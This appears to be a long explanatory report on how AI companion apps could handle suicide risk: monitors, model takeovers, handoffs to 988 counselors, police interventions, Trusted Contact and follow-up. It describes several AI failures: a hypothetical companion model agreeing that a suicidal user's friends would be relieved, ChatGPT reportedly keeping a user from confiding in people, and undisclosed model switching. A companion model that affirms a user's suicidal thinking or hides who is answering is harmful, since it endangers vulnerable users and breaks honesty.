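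Under another California bill, AB 1988, if a user expressed twice within 72 hours a credible intent to harm himself or someone else, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The user would see links to 988 in the meantime. The moderator would have to decide what to do next but would not have to talk to the user. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) last lists the bill with a Senate committee, and it does not appear to have become law. New York lawmakers passed a stricter bill on chatbots and children in June 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that it went to Governor Kathy Hochul.

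### Connecting a user directly to a counselor

Some products already involve a person. Grow Therapy alerts the user's therapist when it pauses a chat, and ChatGPT can alert a contact the user has chosen. Neither arrangement connects the user directly to a crisis counselor.

A button that opens a call or text to 988 would be a good start. To turn it into a warm transfer, a company would also have to keep the companion model available until the counselor answers, brief the counselor, and notice if the connection fails.

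NENA explains that people who contact 988 by text or online chat are first offered a short survey, which the Lifeline uses to decide where to send them and how urgently. If the Lifeline agreed, a companion app could let the user attach the briefing to his answers. The counselor could read it in a few seconds, and the user might not have to explain everything again.

It is harder for the app to know whether the transfer has worked. If the counselor joins a chat inside the app, the company can see that she has answered. If the user phones 988, the companion model may have to ask him whether someone picked up. If he doesn't reply, he may be talking to the counselor or may have given up. The company should decide in advance how long to wait before asking again and when a staff member should try to reach him.

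The companion model also needs to stop at the right time. In NENA's sample agreement, a 911 dispatcher who transfers someone to a crisis line can stay on the call until the crisis line says it is fine to disconnect. A companion model could stop at the same point, so that the user doesn't have to answer a counselor and a chatbot at once.

### A sample handoff note

Suppose the man who was finding a new home for his dog said yes when the companion model asked about suicide, and has now agreed to text with a counselor. The note below is an untested draft that adapts NENA's list for his case. The consent column is a suggestion rather than a summary of privacy law.

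| Part of the note | What the counselor reads | Does he need to consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | "A monitor wrote this note and Dana, our reviewer on duty, checked it. Her direct number and the reference number for this conversation are below." | No |
| What he has agreed to | "He agreed at 1:10 a.m. to text with you and share this note. He has not agreed to a visit from emergency services or to us contacting his sister." | No, this is the record of his consent |
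| Reason for concern | "He says he has thought about suicide today and wants to die. He doesn't know whether he will act tonight. He says he has not harmed himself." | Yes |
| His situation | "He had a breakup recently and is giving up his dog. He says his friends will be relieved not to worry about him. He is close to his sister." | Yes |
| What we don't know | "We have not asked whether he is alone or has been drinking." | Yes |
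| What we have tried | "He refused 988 at first because he was afraid of the police. He agreed after we explained when they might come." | Yes |
| How to reach him | "His first name, phone number and town are below. We don't have his street address." | Yes, except in an emergency |
| If the connection drops | "Please text him once. If he doesn't answer within five minutes, call Dana. The companion model will also encourage him to reconnect." | Yes, for the use of his number |

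The emergency exception should follow the Lifeline's rule on sending help without consent. When that rule applies, a trained person could share the user's name, number and location. The rest of his story should stay private unless responders need it to help him safely.

He should see the note before anyone sends it and be able to correct it or remove parts of it. If he would rather not send a note, the company should still connect him with the counselor, since he may want to tell her himself.

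The note leaves out the full transcript, which would take too long to read and might include secrets unrelated to tonight. It also leaves out the monitor's risk score, because a counselor who reads "29% risk" can't tell what the number is based on or whether it is high for this app. She can, however, immediately use the fact that he doesn't know whether he will act. She should still make her own assessment, since the monitor may have misinterpreted what he said and his answers may have changed.

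A replacement model needs a different briefing. It can read the whole conversation in seconds, so a short summary would throw away useful detail. It doesn't need his phone number or street address, although it does need to know his country to suggest the right helpline. Its instructions should include:

- which of the first model's replies were harmful or mistaken
- which safety questions he has not answered
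- which kinds of help he has refused, and why
- what the company has told him about the change of model

The company should also label the earlier replies as another model's words, because models are worse at correcting mistakes that appear to be their own. If the first companion agreed with the user that his friends would be better off without him, the replacement should be able to reject that statement.

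A company may not need new permission to move the conversation to another of its own models if the user has already agreed to that kind of processing. Sending it to a different company is closer to sharing it with a stranger, so the first company should ask him before doing so. If the new model later connects him with a counselor, she will need the first note, updated to include anything he has told that model.

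## How do monitoring and takeover affect trust and consent?

A user who agrees to a warm transfer knows he will be talking to someone new. In September 2025, OpenAI began switching some ChatGPT users to a different model mid-conversation without asking or notifying them. This is the closest real case to a monitor that takes over, and many users who noticed were angry.

### When ChatGPT changed models mid-conversation

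ChatGPT switched models through its router, software that selects which model answers each message. If a user wrote about something sensitive or emotional, the router could send that message to a model OpenAI considered better suited, and the next message might go back to the model the user had chosen. A takeover could therefore last a single reply, and the user might notice only a change of tone.

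Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to what he called "strong reactions" by explaining that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He compared it to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to slower reasoning models. He added that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked," but a user who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask.

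OpenAI had first presented this kind of routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", according to the technology news site The Decoder. But Turley's statement covered sensitive and emotional topics in general. One user's technical review found that ChatGPT often sent even harmless personal messages and questions about its own persona or awareness to a stricter model labeled gpt-5-chat-safety. One person's tests can't show how often this happened in ordinary conversations, but they suggest that the router reacted to much more than acute distress.

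In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a paying subscriber complained that ChatGPT switched to a more restricted model and stayed on it, which doesn't fit Turley's description of temporary switching. The subscriber suspected a bug, but the router might instead have been considering the whole conversation and repeatedly flagging it. One message that triggered a switch was about office politics at an imaginary company.

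OpenAI later invited questions on Reddit about its new model, GPT-5.1. The thread drew more than 1,200 comments, and The Decoder reports that the biggest complaint was about the router. People who had selected an older model received replies labeled as coming from a different one. They said the router had reacted to complaints about work and to fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games. Some wanted paying customers to be able to turn it off.

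These complaints show that some users objected, but not how many. Reddit's OpenAI forum attracts unusually engaged and technical people, and 1,200 comments is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Someone the second model helped through a bad night may never have known about the switch, and so would have had no reason to post. The complaints also don't show whether the second model's replies were safer.

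A more accurate router would have spared the people playing Dungeons & Dragons, but it would not have resolved the complaint about consent. OpenAI has a reasonable argument against letting users opt out, because someone who depends on a model that agrees with everything he says might be the first to turn the safeguard off. But that argument doesn't justify keeping him uninformed, since OpenAI could have made the router compulsory and still told users above the reply that a different model had written it, and why. Some replies were labeled by the time of the Reddit thread, and people were still angry, so notice alone probably won't satisfy a user who wants a choice.

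In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* explains that these users now got GPT-5.2 Instant by default, even when they were distressed. OpenAI justified removing the safety feature by pointing out that this model scored better on safety tests. But the main reasons seem to have been commercial. Reasoning models were expensive to run and could take minutes to reply, which an unnamed source said had reduced daily use.

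Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router, even though paying users had been asking to turn it off. Free users lost a safeguard that many had probably never heard of. They are better off if GPT-5.2 Instant handles distress at least as well as the models it replaced, because a companion model that responds safely doesn't need a takeover. But people can't rely on a protection, or object to it, if a company adds and removes it without telling them.

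### Does the threat of police keep people quiet?

Unlike ChatGPT's router, which changed which model replied, a crisis line can send someone to a caller's door, and some callers say less because of it. Trans Lifeline, a peer support line that doesn't send help without consent, published and helped fund a study of this problem, *The Problem with 988*. Leigh, Latty and colleagues surveyed 210 people who had been through a crisis or serious distress in the previous five years and interviewed 26 people who had sought help from a crisis line.

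Eighty-six of the people surveyed had talked to someone at a crisis line. The researchers asked them whether they would feel comfortable sharing how suicidal they were if they knew that 911 could trace their location and send responders. Fifty-four (63%) said no, 24 said yes and eight were unsure.

Some interviewees described weighing what to tell a counselor and what to hold back. One said the threat behind the conversation "makes it really hard to be vulnerable." Others avoided crisis lines altogether. Of the 75 survey respondents who thought they were unlikely to contact one, 66 said they didn't want to deal with emergency responders and 60 said they didn't want to end up in a psychiatric hospital.

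The study can't show how common this fear is among callers in general. The researchers recruited people by word of mouth and later only through networks they knew. They aimed for a sample in which at least half were people of color and at least half had used a crisis line. They offered a $40 gift card, which attracted many fake responses, and in the first round they threw out 171 responses and kept 124.

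About half of the final sample was trans, a far larger share than in the general population. Among the trans people who had talked to a crisis line, 41 of 54 (76%) would not have felt comfortable being open if 911 could trace them, compared with 13 of the other 32 people (41%). The result from a representative sample would probably have been closer to 41%, although 32 people are too few for a precise estimate. The question also asked about comfort, and people can tell a counselor something despite feeling uncomfortable.

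Seventeen of the 86 had experienced an emergency response after contacting a crisis line. Eleven found it helpful and 12 found it harmful, so at least six found it both. For example, a person could be glad to be alive but never want to call again.

Callers may overestimate the risk. The Trevor Project, a crisis line for LGBTQ+ young people, gave the researchers its figures for the first ten months of 2022. Emergency services became involved without the caller's consent or knowledge in 152 of 127,599 calls, or about one in 840. No other service in the 988 network completed the researchers' request for data. SAMHSA took two years to acknowledge a formal request for records and then provided nothing about emergency interventions. Callers are unlikely to judge the risk accurately when most of the organizations that have the figures don't share them.

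In a 2024 explanation of why its centers may involve the police, the 988 Lifeline acknowledges that an involuntary intervention can cause trauma and shame, leave someone with medical bills and "deter those in need from seeking future crisis/mental health support". Counselors have to learn about these harms in training. The acknowledgment is stronger evidence than the same statement from a critic would be, because the Lifeline is defending the practice.

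Researchers with no connection to Trans Lifeline have also found some indirect evidence. A Missouri counselor told Shields and colleagues that callers become nervous when they hear the word "emergency". Some callers in Kalafat and Gould's follow-up interviews had kept suicidal thoughts from their counselors. They may have feared the police, felt ashamed, or never been asked. This is hard to study directly because people who never call don't appear in a crisis line's records.

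Emily Krebs of Fordham University, who also worked on Trans Lifeline's study, thinks crisis lines should give up involuntary interventions. She told Mad in America that ending them might lead to some callers' deaths, but would let more people call without fear and ultimately save more lives.

Whether she is right depends on numbers that nobody has. To see which ones matter, suppose a companion app has 1,500 users in danger in a given week. The company sends the police to ten of them, and each visit raises the user's chance of surviving by 5 percentage points, so the visits save half a life a week on average. Suppose also that 150 of these users hide their suicidal thoughts because they have heard about the visits. The policy leads to more deaths than it prevents if being open would have raised their average chance of surviving by more than about 0.33 percentage points. If only 15 users hide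 their thoughts, the increase would have to be more than about 3.3 points.

A company can't learn which of these is closer to the truth by counting successful police visits, because its data doesn't include the people who kept quiet.

### Do a crisis line's reasons apply to a companion app?

The 988 Lifeline still requires counselors to send help without consent as a last resort. The main arguments for this are that the caller chose to contact a suicide prevention service, that suicidal people are usually ambivalent about dying, and that a suicide also harms other people.

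The 988 Lifeline argues that someone who contacts a service whose stated mission is to prevent suicide appears to have some wish to live. This is a fair inference, but wanting to live isn't the same as agreeing to a police visit. Leigh and colleagues point out that 988 advertises itself as private and confidential without mentioning that it may send emergency services, so some callers don't know this could happen.

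The argument is much weaker for a companion app. A user may have opened the app months ago to talk about a film, and he never chose a suicide prevention service. He may even have confided in the model because he believed it couldn't call anyone.

The best reply is that a companion model may have information that no person has. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and depressed, but neither they nor her best friend knew how bad it was. Her therapist didn't know she was suicidal. Months after she died, her friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist named Harry.

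If a company does nothing in such a case because the user didn't sign up for suicide prevention, nobody does anything. Someone who smells gas coming from a neighbor's house can knock on the door without working for the gas company. On this view, a company's responsibility depends much more on what it knows and what it can do than on the purpose of the app.

I find this convincing as a reason to act, but less so as a reason to call the police.

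Rottenberg talked to ChatGPT for months, whereas a crisis counselor may have only minutes. During those months, ChatGPT could have kept asking what stopped her from telling her therapist, or helped her write a message to her mother. According to NPR, it recommended 988, but nobody knows whether she contacted the line. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. But if Rottenberg had expected ChatGPT to alert somebody, she might have told nobody.

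**Suicidal people are usually ambivalent.** 988 Lifeline cites research that people generally remain ambivalent until they are either safe or dead. It also says that suicidal distress can narrow people's thinking until they can't see other ways to end their pain, and that psychosis, alcohol or drugs can further impair their judgment. All of this can also be true of people using a companion chatbot. But opening a chatbot isn't a sign of ambivalence the way calling a crisis line is, so a monitor has to look for signs of it in what the user writes.

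Ambivalence also justifies gaining time better than it justifies using force. If a suicidal user partly wants to live, a patient conversation may strengthen that wish, while an unexpected police visit could weaken it. And if a company treats every refusal as a symptom of distorted thinking, the user has no way to refuse. It is safer to ask him, before he is in crisis, what he would want done during one.

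**A suicide harms other people.** This argument applies equally to chatbots, since a family's grief doesn't depend on whether the person last spoke to a chatbot or a counselor. But it would justify almost anyone overriding a suicidal person's wishes, so it can't settle whether a software company should. Interventions can harm other people too. 988 Lifeline warns that a police visit can traumatize a household, expose a young person whose parents don't know he is gay, or put someone with a violent partner in more danger. A company that knows a user only through his messages may not know that he lives with such a partner.

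Ambivalence and harm to others are good reasons for a company to try hard to keep a user alive, but they don't give the company the authority that a crisis line gets, at least in part, from the caller's decision to call. The obvious way for the company to get that authority is to ask the user for it.

### Does OpenAI contact the police?

OpenAI treats threats to other people differently from threats to oneself. In August 2025, it said that trained staff could alert the police to an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, keeps the distinction. The company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. For self-harm, ChatGPT shows crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, tells the user to seek emergency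 help. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a different policy for adults since then.

The rules for teenagers are stricter. *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects "imminent harm" from user*, a repost of a news story, quotes OpenAI as planning to contact the parents of a distressed minor and, if it can't reach them, the authorities "in case of imminent harm." OpenAI also planned to treat users as teenagers when it was unsure of their age. An adult mistaken for a teenager could therefore come under a policy he had no reason to think applied to him.

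ChatGPT's users didn't sign up for a service that sends police, so their choice to use it is weak evidence that they consent to this. That supports OpenAI's policy of not contacting the police about adults at risk of suicide. But under this policy, nobody may come for a user who has begun an attempt and won't call for help himself. The word "currently" in the policy also creates a problem for consent, because a user who has confided in ChatGPT can't take back what he said if OpenAI later changes the policy. A company that wants to start contacting the police should tell users first and apply the new rule only to what they write afterward.

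### Agreeing in advance

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which it launched in May 2026, lets adults agree to a gentler kind of intervention before they need it. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes how it works:

1. The user chooses one adult in ChatGPT's settings. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role, and the feature becomes active only if she accepts within a week.
2. Automated monitoring looks for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern.
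3. If it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify his contact. It also encourages him to reach out to her himself and suggests how to begin.
4. Trained reviewers read the conversation and decide whether the situation may be serious.
5. If they decide that it may be, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message. She learns that suicide came up in a worrying way and that she should check in, but she doesn't see the conversation.

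The warning in step 3 is the best part of the design because it gives the user a chance to tell his sister himself before OpenAI does. OpenAI also promises that if he doesn't get this warning, it won't send the conversation to human review or notify his contact. This is far more open than the router was in September 2025, when users had to ask which model was answering.

The human review protects users from some false alarms. False alarms matter because even a message without details reveals something private. A novelist, for example, may not want his sister to think he is suicidal. But the review has limits, since the reviewers know only what he typed.

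It's less clear what the user has agreed to let his sister do once she gets the message. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises her to ask him directly about suicide, listen, and help him find more support. It also tells her to call the emergency services if he may be in immediate danger. Although OpenAI doesn't send the police to adults who may harm themselves, its message could lead someone else to do so. She would have to decide whether to call without having seen what he wrote, and she might not be able to reach him. OpenAI recommends that they talk before he adds her, which would be a good time to discuss when he would want her to call.

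The larger problem is that many users have probably never heard of Trusted Contact. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer who had never used ChatGPT set up an account by phone and found no mention of it. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available by voice. The company also reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

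OpenAI also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. That is better than never mentioning it, but the user would have to decide during a crisis. The contact would also have to accept the invitation before the feature could help, and might be asleep. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

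The psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with people in their support groups who had suicidal thoughts or had survived an attempt. The participants liked the idea of choosing a contact while they were thinking clearly, but they were already used to asking other people for help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, thinks that people who have never told anyone may be more reluctant, because they often believe they are a burden. Trusted Contact may therefore miss people like Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her.

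A psychiatric advance directive lets a person give more detailed instructions, including which treatments she would accept or refuse in a crisis and who should make decisions for her. Its legal force varies by jurisdiction.

A companion app could borrow the idea without creating a legal document. When a user signs up, or on a calm day later, it could ask him:

- whom it should contact first, and whom it should never contact
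- what usually helps him when he feels suicidal
- whether he would rather talk to a counselor by phone or by text
- what he would want if he stopped replying after describing an attempt

His answers would be much more useful than a single yes or no. A user who is afraid of the police might still agree to a mobile crisis team, and one who doesn't get along with his parents could make sure nobody calls them. Agreeing in advance also partly answers a concern that Ysabel Garcia, a critic of forced treatment, raised with Mad in America. She questions how voluntary a caller's consent can be when the counselor could send someone anyway. A user who makes his choice when he isn't in crisis is under much less pressure.

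He may also change his mind. Suppose he chose his sister in March, and in October he tells the companion model that he wants to die and that it mustn't tell her. The October refusal is more recent, and he and his sister may have fallen out over the summer. But he may have chosen her in March because he expected to refuse later.

OpenAI lets users remove their contact at any time, which respects their most recent decision but also lets them remove the safeguard in the middle of a crisis. A company could instead ask users at the start how it should treat a later refusal. One user might want his sister to be told even if he objects during a crisis, while another might want to decide each time. If the first user later objects, the companion model should remind him of his earlier choice and ask whether anything has changed between him and his sister. A trained person should then decide whether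 to tell her, because a companion model could easily mistake a family quarrel for a symptom.

### Should users know about the monitor?

All of this assumes that users know a person or a program may be reading. Many apparently did not know. When OpenAI explained in August 2025 that staff reviewed some conversations about harming others, heise online reported it as a revelation in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* and asked the company whether it scanned every chat.

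People may be more honest when they don't think about who is watching, and this is the best argument for telling users little about monitoring. A monitor can't respond to suicidal thoughts that a user hides from it. The table compares four ways to handle this. The advantages and problems it lists are plausible guesses, not measured effects.

| What the company tells users | Advantage | What can go wrong |
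|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Users may speak more freely | They find out, and then trust neither the monitor nor the companion model |
| A paragraph in the privacy policy | Anyone who looks for the information can find it | Hardly anyone looks |
| A short explanation when they sign up | They can decide what to share | Some hide suicidal thoughts, and others forget the explanation |
| A notice when the monitor acts | The user knows what is happening and can respond | The news comes when he is already upset |

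Saying nothing about a monitor is a poor choice even for a company that cares only about safety. ChatGPT's users quickly noticed the router and shared their findings, so a company with millions of users probably can't keep a monitor secret for long. Users who discover it by accident may also assume the worst, for example that it reports everyone to the police.

People who have used crisis lines seem to want to be told that a line may send emergency responders. In the survey by Leigh and colleagues, 69 of the 86 respondents thought that crisis lines should always be transparent about their use of emergency responders. Interviewees wanted counselors to explain the possibility at the start of every conversation. The sample isn't representative, but even people who feared an intervention evidently preferred to be told it could happen.

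Users probably care more about what the monitor can do than whether it exists. A monitor that can only improve the companion model's next reply is much less threatening than one that can call an ambulance. An explanation that mentions only "safety monitoring" doesn't tell users which kind they have. For a company with a policy like OpenAI's for adults, a better version might be: "A separate system checks this chat for signs that you're in danger. It can show you a helpline, and with your permission it can alert someone you've chosen. We don't call the police about self-harm." The last sentence would reassure some users, and the company would have to make sure it stayed true.

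Combining the last two rows in the table seems best. The explanation at sign-up lets people make choices in advance, and the notice reminds them when it matters. A user who has agreed to monitoring doesn't need a notice each time the companion model privately gets advice on its wording. But he should know when a different model takes over, when a person may read the conversation, and when anyone outside the company may learn about it. If he is in immediate danger, the company should help him first and explain as soon as it can.

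A company could test how much its explanation of the monitor affects what people disclose. It could tell every new user about the monitor and give a random half a more specific explanation that includes what the monitor can't do. Later, it could invite everyone to take a confidential survey run by outside researchers. The survey would ask whether they had felt suicidal and whether they had told the companion model. If the specific explanation made people disclose less, more people in that group would report having felt suicidal without telling the model. The researchers would also need a plan for anyone who told them about a current danger, and they would have to explain it before the survey began.

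## What should happen after an intervention?

A caller may still be in danger after a crisis center has called 911. Responders can go to the wrong address, and the caller can leave before they arrive or persuade them that nothing is wrong. For years, many centers couldn't tell which of these had happened.

### Did help arrive?

Before its first national policy took effect, the Lifeline asked 130 centers about their practices. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline paper reports that 54% checked whether emergency services had reached the caller, and 42% took responsibility for the caller if help had not arrived. Yet 82% routinely called back at-risk callers they hadn't sent help to. Centers were therefore less likely to keep trying with people who had refused help, some of whom were probably in the most danger. Some directors thought callers wouldn't want to hear from them after they "sent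 the cops out". A few hadn't considered the caller their responsibility once they had called 911.

LifeNet, a center in New York City, used a reference number from the 911 operator to check whether an ambulance had taken the caller to a hospital. From 1997 to 2004, 31.6% of its rescues did not end with a trip to the hospital, and LifeNet often arranged for an outreach team to visit those callers at home. Some of them may not have needed a hospital, but police officers with little training in suicide risk may also believe a caller who says it was all a mistake. A center therefore can't assume that a caller is safe just because officers spoke to her.

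All centers now have to confirm contact, and the 988 Lifeline policy extends this to visits by a mobile crisis team if the person hasn't agreed to one or is still at imminent risk. Each center needs a plan for when contact fails. The 988 Lifeline guide suggests calling the person again, asking a friend or relative to check on her, contacting her therapist, sending a mobile crisis team, or asking the police to keep checking until someone knows she is safe. The rule is sensible but unproven, since no study seems to have compared centers that confirm contact with centers that don't.

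Confirming how an intervention ended takes staff. The Veterans Crisis Line, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs for veterans and their families, has assistants who do little else. They give the police the caller's details, track the visit and tell the counselor how it ended. If a caller agrees to go to a hospital instead, they check with the hospital that the caller arrived. The VA inspector general's *Review of Emergency Dispatch and Facility Transport Processes* (2026) counts 60,551 emergency dispatches in the year to September 2025, or about 166 a day.

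Until January 2026, each request went only to the team of assistants linked to the counselor, even if that team was busy and another was free. This arrangement dated from when staff worked in three offices. Managers also based the number of assistants on the number of counselors, not on the assistants' workload, and weekends were short-staffed. Nobody VA OIG interviewed knew of a caller harmed by a delay. Still, a company could easily make the same staffing mistake if it based night staffing on how many users are online and ignored how many people its reviewers are still trying to reach.

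A company that alerts a user's sister should also find out whether she reached him. It could put a button in the message for her to press once she has talked to him. If she hasn't pressed it within an agreed time, a reviewer could message the user and then try the next person he has named. Otherwise the company, like the centers that didn't check, won't know whether anyone reached him.

### Who calls the next day?

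Suicidal thoughts often return after a good call. Gould reports that in one of her team's early studies, callers' hopelessness and psychological pain continued to ease in the weeks after the call, but their intent to die did not, and 43.2% had suicidal thoughts again. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 1,656 young people who had called a hotline in China. Within a year, 278 of them (16.8%) had made a suicide attempt or otherwise acted on their suicidal thoughts. The true share may be higher, because callers the researchers couldn't reach were more likely to have reported high intent.

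American centers now have to offer follow-up to anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours. 988 Lifeline's *Crisis Center Guidance* (2023) describes how it works:

1. The counselor asks for consent, and also asks when to call, whether to leave a voicemail and what to do if someone else answers.
2. A trained person calls 24 to 72 hours later. If the caller doesn't pick up, the center tries at least three times, including once on a different day.
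3. They discuss how she is, reassess her risk, update her safety plan and look at what other help she needs.
4. She gets at least one more follow-up contact, and she knows when the follow-up will end.

The person who follows up with a caller is often not the one she first talked to. The guidance recommends telling her this in advance and explaining what the new person will be able to see, in case she is worried about privacy or having to repeat her story. This is good advice for any service that changes who the user is talking to, including a companion app.

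In a 2017 study by Gould's team, 41 counselors at six centers followed up with 550 callers. Counselors completed a questionnaire about each follow-up call, and researchers interviewed callers by phone. Of the callers interviewed, 79.6% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves and 90.6% said it had kept them safe. SPRC's *Crisis Center Follow-Up Calls Reduce Risk of Suicide* adds that callers were more likely to report success if their counselor had discussed places to go for distraction, people to call, safe or no use of alcohol and drugs, and their reasons for dying.

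The study had no control group, so the SPRC headline overstates the evidence. An unknown number of these callers would have stayed alive and safe without the follow-up calls. These interviews also left out anyone who had died or declined to be interviewed, and people tend to be generous when judging someone who took the trouble to call them.

Randomized trials give firmer evidence, though mostly for a different group. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* combines trials in adults who had already attempted suicide. In 23 studies, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower among people offered a brief intervention or contact, with a plausible range of 5% to 46%. If 15 in 100 people would otherwise attempt suicide again, about 11 would with the extra contact. The reviewers had moderate confidence in this result, and the trials varied considerably. The review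 did not include deaths among its main outcomes, but 988 Lifeline cites a five-country study in which nine contacts over up to 18 months reduced suicides among people who had left an emergency department.

The evidence from a crisis line is less encouraging. For a year, the Veterans Crisis Line sent "caring letters", short supportive messages that contain no requests, to veterans who had contacted it. The University of Washington's *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis* reports that the letters did not reduce suicide attempts, although veterans who received them used more VA health services. The researchers randomized who signed the letters but not who received them, so differences between veterans who got letters and those who didn't could have hidden a benefit or caused the increase in service use.

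An automatic message from a companion app seems closer to a letter than to a phone call from a nurse. The trials therefore support calls from a person much more strongly than check-ins sent by the companion model. Automatic check-ins are still only a proposal, but they may be worth trying because they cost almost nothing.

People can also get too many calls. In *Patient perspectives on an intervention after suicide attempt*, patients liked the continuity of regular calls from a nurse, and one compared her to "a friend calling back to check in on me". But some found very frequent calls intrusive or disliked not knowing when the next one would come. A companion model should agree with the user on when it will check in. It also shouldn't use the check-in to draw him into another long chat, which would serve the company's interests better than his.

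### A death after a text conversation

VA OIG's *A Patient’s Suicide Following Veterans Crisis Line Mismanagement and Deficient Follow-Up Actions* (2023) describes a case where supervision and follow-up both failed. A veteran in their thirties texted the Veterans Crisis Line at 10:14 one night in early 2021 and died by suicide at 11:40.

The counselor recorded a safety plan in which the veteran would text a relative and go to them, and the relative would put anything dangerous out of reach. The veteran stopped replying at 11:02 without confirming any of these steps. The counselor sent a last message at about 11:29 and closed the conversation. The veteran did text the relative but never appeared, and the relative went to look.

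During the conversation, the veteran had hinted at having just rehearsed the suicide plan, and the counselor didn't ask about it. The veteran had also offered to let the counselor talk to the relative. The counselor later told inspectors that the line didn't involve family members, which contradicted the line's guidance. The guidance allowed counselors to end a text conversation after 15 minutes of silence. VA OIG still concluded that this counselor had underestimated the danger and should have tried to phone, though nobody can know whether a call would have saved the veteran.

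The counselor's regular job was silently monitoring other people's conversations. This shift was overtime, and the line had no process for monitoring staff who covered shifts on overtime. So when the inspectors asked three years later, nobody had monitored this counselor's own conversations since January 2019. The line had offered texting since 2011 but had never kept the conversations. Its managers had the counselor's notes, which made the safety plan look much firmer than it was. Inspectors could judge what had happened because the relative gave them screenshots of 80 of the veteran's messages.

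The follow-up was slow, and it was cruel to the family. A case manager at the veteran's hospital phoned on each of the next two days and got no answer. The case manager asked the sheriff's department to check and learned of the death on the fourth day. A second relative complained to the crisis line a week later and asked for a reply, but nobody called back. Caring letters addressed to the veteran kept arriving for nearly three months.

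The VA OIG page for the case lists all 14 recommendations as implemented, the last in December 2025, but the line may still have problems. In June 2025, GAO found that callers with complex needs were increasingly reaching staff who might not have had the special training to help them.

A company could avoid several of these failures fairly cheaply. Its monitor could treat a safety plan as unfinished until the user says he has carried out the urgent parts, and alert a reviewer if he stops replying before then. The company should check a sample of its reviewers' decisions, including those of its most senior reviewers. It also needs a simple way for relatives to report a death, because companion apps may send messages inviting users to come back, and grieving relatives shouldn't have to read them.

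### When the companion changes

Crisis line callers usually talk to a stranger and expect a different one next time, but someone who has talked to the same AI companion for a year may care a great deal whether it is still the same companion after a takeover.

The best-known study of this concerns the companion app Replika, which removed erotic roleplay in early 2023. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that the change led users to feel that their companion's identity had been lost. This feeling predicted whether they mourned the old companion and thought less of the new one. The name and account were the same, so keeping those isn't enough to make a companion seem like itself.

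Users of general chatbots can react the same way. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within days to bring the model back and called its sudden removal a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

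Platformer recommends giving users several months' notice before a model disappears. Notice is fair to users, but it may not prevent grief. Anthropic gave about two months' notice before it shut off three of its Claude 3 models, and around 200 people still attended a mock funeral in San Francisco.

These reactions show distress, which is different from clinical harm. A person can cry over a lost companion and still sleep, go to work and see friends. Clinical harm would mean problems such as new or worse suicidal thoughts, self-harm, a depressive episode, or being unable to manage ordinary life. Reddit posts can't show how often that happens, because they come from people upset enough to write and don't include a clinical assessment. To find out, researchers would need to measure users' symptoms before and after a change and compare them with those of similar users whose companion stayed the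 same.

A company shouldn't keep a dangerous companion model running just because its users would miss it, since losing it may upset a user and still make him safer. But someone who was suicidal last night may have been relying on that model to get through the morning, and losing it could add to the danger. If he says he misses it, the new model should acknowledge the loss and then ask directly whether he is having thoughts of suicide, without assuming that his grief is a symptom or that it is harmless.

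### Three ways back

The user may want his companion back the next day. Suppose the man who was giving up his dog told his companion that his friends would be relieved to stop worrying about him, and the companion agreed. The monitor replaced it with another model, which connected him with a crisis counselor. His sister stayed the night, and the counselor will call him on Thursday. He opens the app at nine the next morning.

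| | Resume at once | Resume with a summary and new limits | Wait for a person to restore access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What he finds** | His companion, as if nothing had happened | His companion, and a short summary that he can correct | A notice that his companion is paused, and a simpler assistant that can help him contact people |
| **What it remembers** | The whole chat, including its own harmful reply | That he talked about suicide, that its reply was harmful, and whatever he wants it to know about his plan | The assistant knows his safety plan if he has shared it |
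| **What it says** | "Good morning! Any luck finding a home for the dog?" | "I'm glad you're back. I agreed last night that your friends would be relieved, and I was wrong. Another model took over because of it. Are you safe this morning?" | "Your companion gave you a harmful answer, so we paused it. You did nothing wrong. Dana, our reviewer, will decide by noon whether it can come back." |
| **What can go wrong** | It treats a warning sign as small talk, or repeats its mistake | The summary is inaccurate, or he feels watched | He is alone with his thoughts, and next time he says less |

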